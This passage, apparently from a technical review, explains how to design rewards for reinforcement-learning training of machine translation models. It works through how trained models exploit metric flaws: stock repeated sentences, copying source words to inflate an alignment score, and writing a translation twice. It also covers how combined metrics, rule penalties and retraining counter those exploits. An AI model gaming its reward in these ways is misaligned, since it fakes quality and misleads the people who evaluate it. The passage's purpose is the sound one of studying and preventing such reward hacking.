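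With a better reward, the strength of the penalty may hardly matter. Ye and colleagues tried six penalty strengths, with $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05, and a reward that included both BLEU and COMET. The average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi stayed between 64.4 and 64.9 and was highest at a $\beta$ of 0.005. Removing the penalty shortened the reasoning before each translation from 278 tokens (at a $\beta$ of 0.001) to 130, but the translations scored almost as well.

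### Adding a second metric

If two metrics have different faults, an output that exploits a fault in one may score badly on the other. Yan and colleagues trained the English–German model on BLEURT combined with BERTScore, and separately on BLEURT combined with COMET. Both combinations ended the repeated sentences, and the entropy of the outputs matched that of the human references.

Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent, compared with a 13 per cent rise in COMET from training on COMET alone. Yan and colleagues also report that, with the combined reward, scores stayed level on metrics that don't use human ratings, whereas training on COMET alone had lowered BLEU by 15 per cent.

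An average of two metrics favours a faulty output only if the output gains more on one metric than it loses on the other. The hotel text scored perhaps 0.1 above a real translation on BLEURT. COMET and BERTScore both fell steeply when it replaced real translations, so averaging BLEURT with either one could cancel that advantage.

Metrics built on the same language model, or trained on the same ratings, are more likely to overrate the same outputs. They also do less to reduce random error. If two metrics have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

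$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Averaging reduces the error by 29 per cent if the two errors are independent, but by only 5 per cent if their correlation is 0.8.

The language model behind a metric doesn't fully predict its faults, though. BLEURT and BERTScore both use BERT, yet BERTScore stopped the collapse, probably because it compares individual words with the reference. MetricX and xCOMET come from different families, but both overrate a translation written out twice, which scored 90 out of 100 on xCOMET. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training format that the two metrics share. Before combining two metrics, a developer should therefore check that the second penalizes the fault that the first one misses.

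After BLEU had fallen under neural rewards alone, Ye and colleagues added it to COMET. Their full reward is

$$r=r_f+r_q-\lambda\,r_{\mathrm{rep}}.$$

The format reward $r_f$ is 1 for output in the required format and −1 otherwise. The quality reward $r_q$ is the sum of BLEU and COMET, each on a scale from 0 to 1, if the format is correct, and −2 if it is wrong. The last term penalises reasoning that repeats 20-word sequences.

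BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi rose together when models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were trained with this reward. This is encouraging, but the reward was not the only difference from the runs in which BLEU fell. These models had also first been trained on about 7,000 examples of reasoning.

When two metrics are added with equal weight, the one whose scores vary more has more influence on training. Suppose BLEU has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the translations in a group, COMET has one of 0.02, and the two are independent. BLEU then accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in their sum, so GRPO trains the model almost entirely on BLEU. Training may look stable while penalising good translations that use different words from the reference. A developer can avoid this by dividing each metric by its typical standard deviation before adding them.

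### Rules that overrule the metric

Simple rules can catch faults that neural metrics miss. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), Zhiwei He and colleagues subtract a penalty from a QE reward if a language detector finds the wrong language or the translation is unusually long or short for its source. For each language pair, the acceptable range covers the most common 50 per cent of length ratios in the training data.

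If the range covers only half of the training sentences, the rule would penalise the other half, most of which are presumably sound translations. A range that narrow limits padding, but it also pushes the model towards translations of average length. The rules also don't make every training method work. MRT brought no meaningful improvement, even when adapted to include the penalty.

Liu and colleagues built similar checks into WALAR, their method for training without references. Its full reward is

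$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ r_{\mathrm{qe}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\mathrm{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{qe}}$ is the MetricX score, from −25 to 0, and $r_{\mathrm{wa}}$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. The symbol $y'$ stands for the translation after a program has masked any words in another language. An output in the wrong language gets the same reward as the worst possible output in the right one, however highly MetricX scores it.

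This penalty can outweigh all other differences in reward within a group. Suppose seven translations have rewards close to 12 and the eighth is in the wrong language. The standard deviation is then about 13, so a one-point difference between two of the seven shrinks to 0.08 in their advantages. From this group, the model learns to use the right language but very little about translating well. It learns nothing from a group in which all eight outputs are in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues probably avoided many such groups by training only on directions where the original model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU.

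The word-alignment term is meant to prevent omissions and invented content. A multilingual language model turns each word into a vector, and two words count as a pair if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With $A$ pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, precision is $A/n$, recall is $A/m$, and combining them gives

$$r_{\mathrm{wa}}=\frac{2A}{m+n}.$$

If a 20-word source and a 20-word translation have 16 pairs, the score is 0.80, which adds 16 points to the reward at a weight of 20. Adding eight invented words to the translation lowers the score to 0.67 and the reward by 2.7 points. That loss would outweigh a MetricX bonus of about 2 points for the invented content. At a weight of 5, the loss would be only 0.7 points, so inventing content would still increase the total reward.

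The alignment term introduced a new fault by rewarding copying, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Suppose a translation copies five of the 20 source words and translates the rest into 15 words, forming 12 pairs with the source. It then has 17 pairs and scores 17 points, more than the complete translation. In preliminary experiments, the language detector struggled to identify such mixed outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore added MaskLID, which finds passages in another language, and masked those passages before checking the language and scoring the alignment. In the example, this leaves 12 pairs and 15 translated words, so the reward falls to 13.7 points. The mask might also remove names that a good translation should keep.

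The formula may have another loophole, because it counts pairs rather than words. If the model writes its translation twice and each source word matches both copies, the formula counts 32 pairs and the score rises to 1.07. The trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca model evidently did not do this often, since its outputs averaged 65 tokens, compared with 62 for the references.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on 1,414 translation directions, again with an xCOMET score that penalises output in the wrong language.

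| Model | spBLEU, before → after | xCOMET, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 → 19.49 | 64.97 → 71.34 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 → 16.97 | 63.16 → 66.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 → 14.25 | 54.06 → 57.90 |

The first model's share of outputs in the wrong language fell from 7.7 to 4.4 per cent. This drop alone would raise xCOMET by only about 2 points, so most of the 6.4-point gain must come from other improvements. The model's average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a language-model judge not used in the reward, also rose from 57.3 to 67.0.

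Human evaluators also preferred the trained model. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they chose its translation in 42 per cent of comparisons and the original model's in 24 per cent. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 per cent, and the remaining comparisons were ties. This is good evidence for the complete reward in those two directions, though not for its separate parts.

Some of the gain is possible without using the reward during training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model on the best of 32 translations, chosen by the same reward, and it achieved 70 per cent of the spBLEU gain and 36 per cent of the xCOMET gain. A developer worried about remaining loopholes could accept this smaller improvement in order to have a fixed set of training examples to inspect.

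The next table shows how the weight of the alignment term affected LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca on validation text. MetricX scores closer to 0 are better.

| Weight | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 already recovers most of the spBLEU and gives the highest xCOMET score. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trust spBLEU more than neural metrics for languages with little text, and because training on MetricX may inflate neural scores. At 25, all three scores get worse. The model may have begun to exploit the alignment term, but each weight has only one result, so the worse scores could also come from an unlucky run.

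### Rewarding individual words

A score for a whole sentence does not show which words raised or lowered it. If one word in 20 is wrong, a low score makes the model less likely to produce the 19 correct words too. Over many samples these effects partly cancel, but they make each update noisier.

Ramos, Fernandes and Martins, three of the researchers behind the original warning about poorly aligned metrics, tried to reduce this noise with new colleagues in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They used xCOMET to mark errors and their severity, then gave each token its own reward. A token that overlaps several errors gets the reward for the worst one. They trained NLLB for English–French with PPO and compared several ways of turning severity into numbers:

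| Rewards for correct, minor, major and critical | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 45.63 | 86.01 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 45.44 | 85.87 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 (MQM) | 45.68 | 85.97 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 41.47 | 82.20 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 46.58 | 87.17 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 45.89 | 85.90 |

The same metric marked the errors in every run, yet the BLEU scores differ by up to 5 points. The researchers conclude that rewards should change gradually, because abrupt changes can destabilise training. But jumps of the same size in the MQM rewards did no harm. The position of the largest jump may matter more. In the worst run, it separates correct words from minor errors, which are probably more common than critical errors and harder for a metric to identify.

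The best set of rewards could favour long translations, because even a critical error earns 1 point and every extra word adds to the total. The researchers expect PPO's limit on each update to prevent this.

They also claim that token-level rewards make training more stable. Their evidence is a plot of the average reward, which rises more steadily with token-level than with sentence-level rewards. However, they note that the two reward scales are not directly comparable. A steadily rising reward also can't rule out a collapse, as the training on BLEURT showed. The plot is therefore weak evidence about whether translation quality was stable, and it does not measure the spread between repeated runs.

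The human evaluation gives better evidence of quality. Two professional translators scored 200 English–German texts from WMT24, sampled evenly across four length ranges. The TowerInstruct model trained with token-level rewards averaged 82.6 out of 100, 2.3 points more than the one trained with sentence-level rewards, and the advantage was clearest on longer texts. With NLLB on the shorter sentences of WMT18, one translator scored the two methods almost equally, and the other scored the sentence-level model 1.5 points higher. This makes sense if token-level rewards help by showing which part of a long text is wrong.

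It is unclear why chrF fell from 67.6 to 60.1 in the English–French experiment with the best set of rewards, although BLEU rose by almost a point. The researchers suggest that the translations used different words from the references, but that should have lowered BLEU as well. They also checked human scores for translations whose chrF fell while xCOMET rose, and the translators preferred these to the sentence-level model's versions. But those translations were English–German, where average chrF had risen, so they do not explain the English–French result.

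Token-level rewards also don't correct the metric's systematic errors. If xCOMET scores a Korean sentence as an excellent Chinese translation, it will probably mark most of the words as correct, and the model will get a reward for each of them.

### Retraining the metric along the way

Another approach is to retrain the metric as the model changes. In the example with the stock sentence, a sample of 200 outputs from the base model has an 18 per cent chance of containing the sentence. After three updates to the model, the chance is over 99 per cent. If people rate a sample at that point, retraining the metric on their ratings can make it score the sentence low before the sentence dominates the model's output.

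One round of retraining may not be enough. When Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial errors, it still missed some wrong numbers and names. Retraining can also make the metric lose what it learned earlier, so the developer should keep the old ratings in its training data. Otherwise the translation model may return to errors the metric used to detect.

The form of the ratings also matters. *RIVAL* (2025) cites ReMedy, a metric that Tan and Monz trained on comparisons between translations to avoid the noise in absolute ratings. *RIVAL* applies iterative and adversarial optimisation to translation. In adversarial training generally, two models learn against each other. For translation, the metric could learn to tell good translations from the translation model's current outputs, while the translation model learns to make its outputs more like the good translations.

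This can reduce the need for new human ratings, but how well it works depends on where the good translations come from. If they are always human references, the metric may learn to recognise typical machine phrasing instead of mistakes, as may have happened in preference training.
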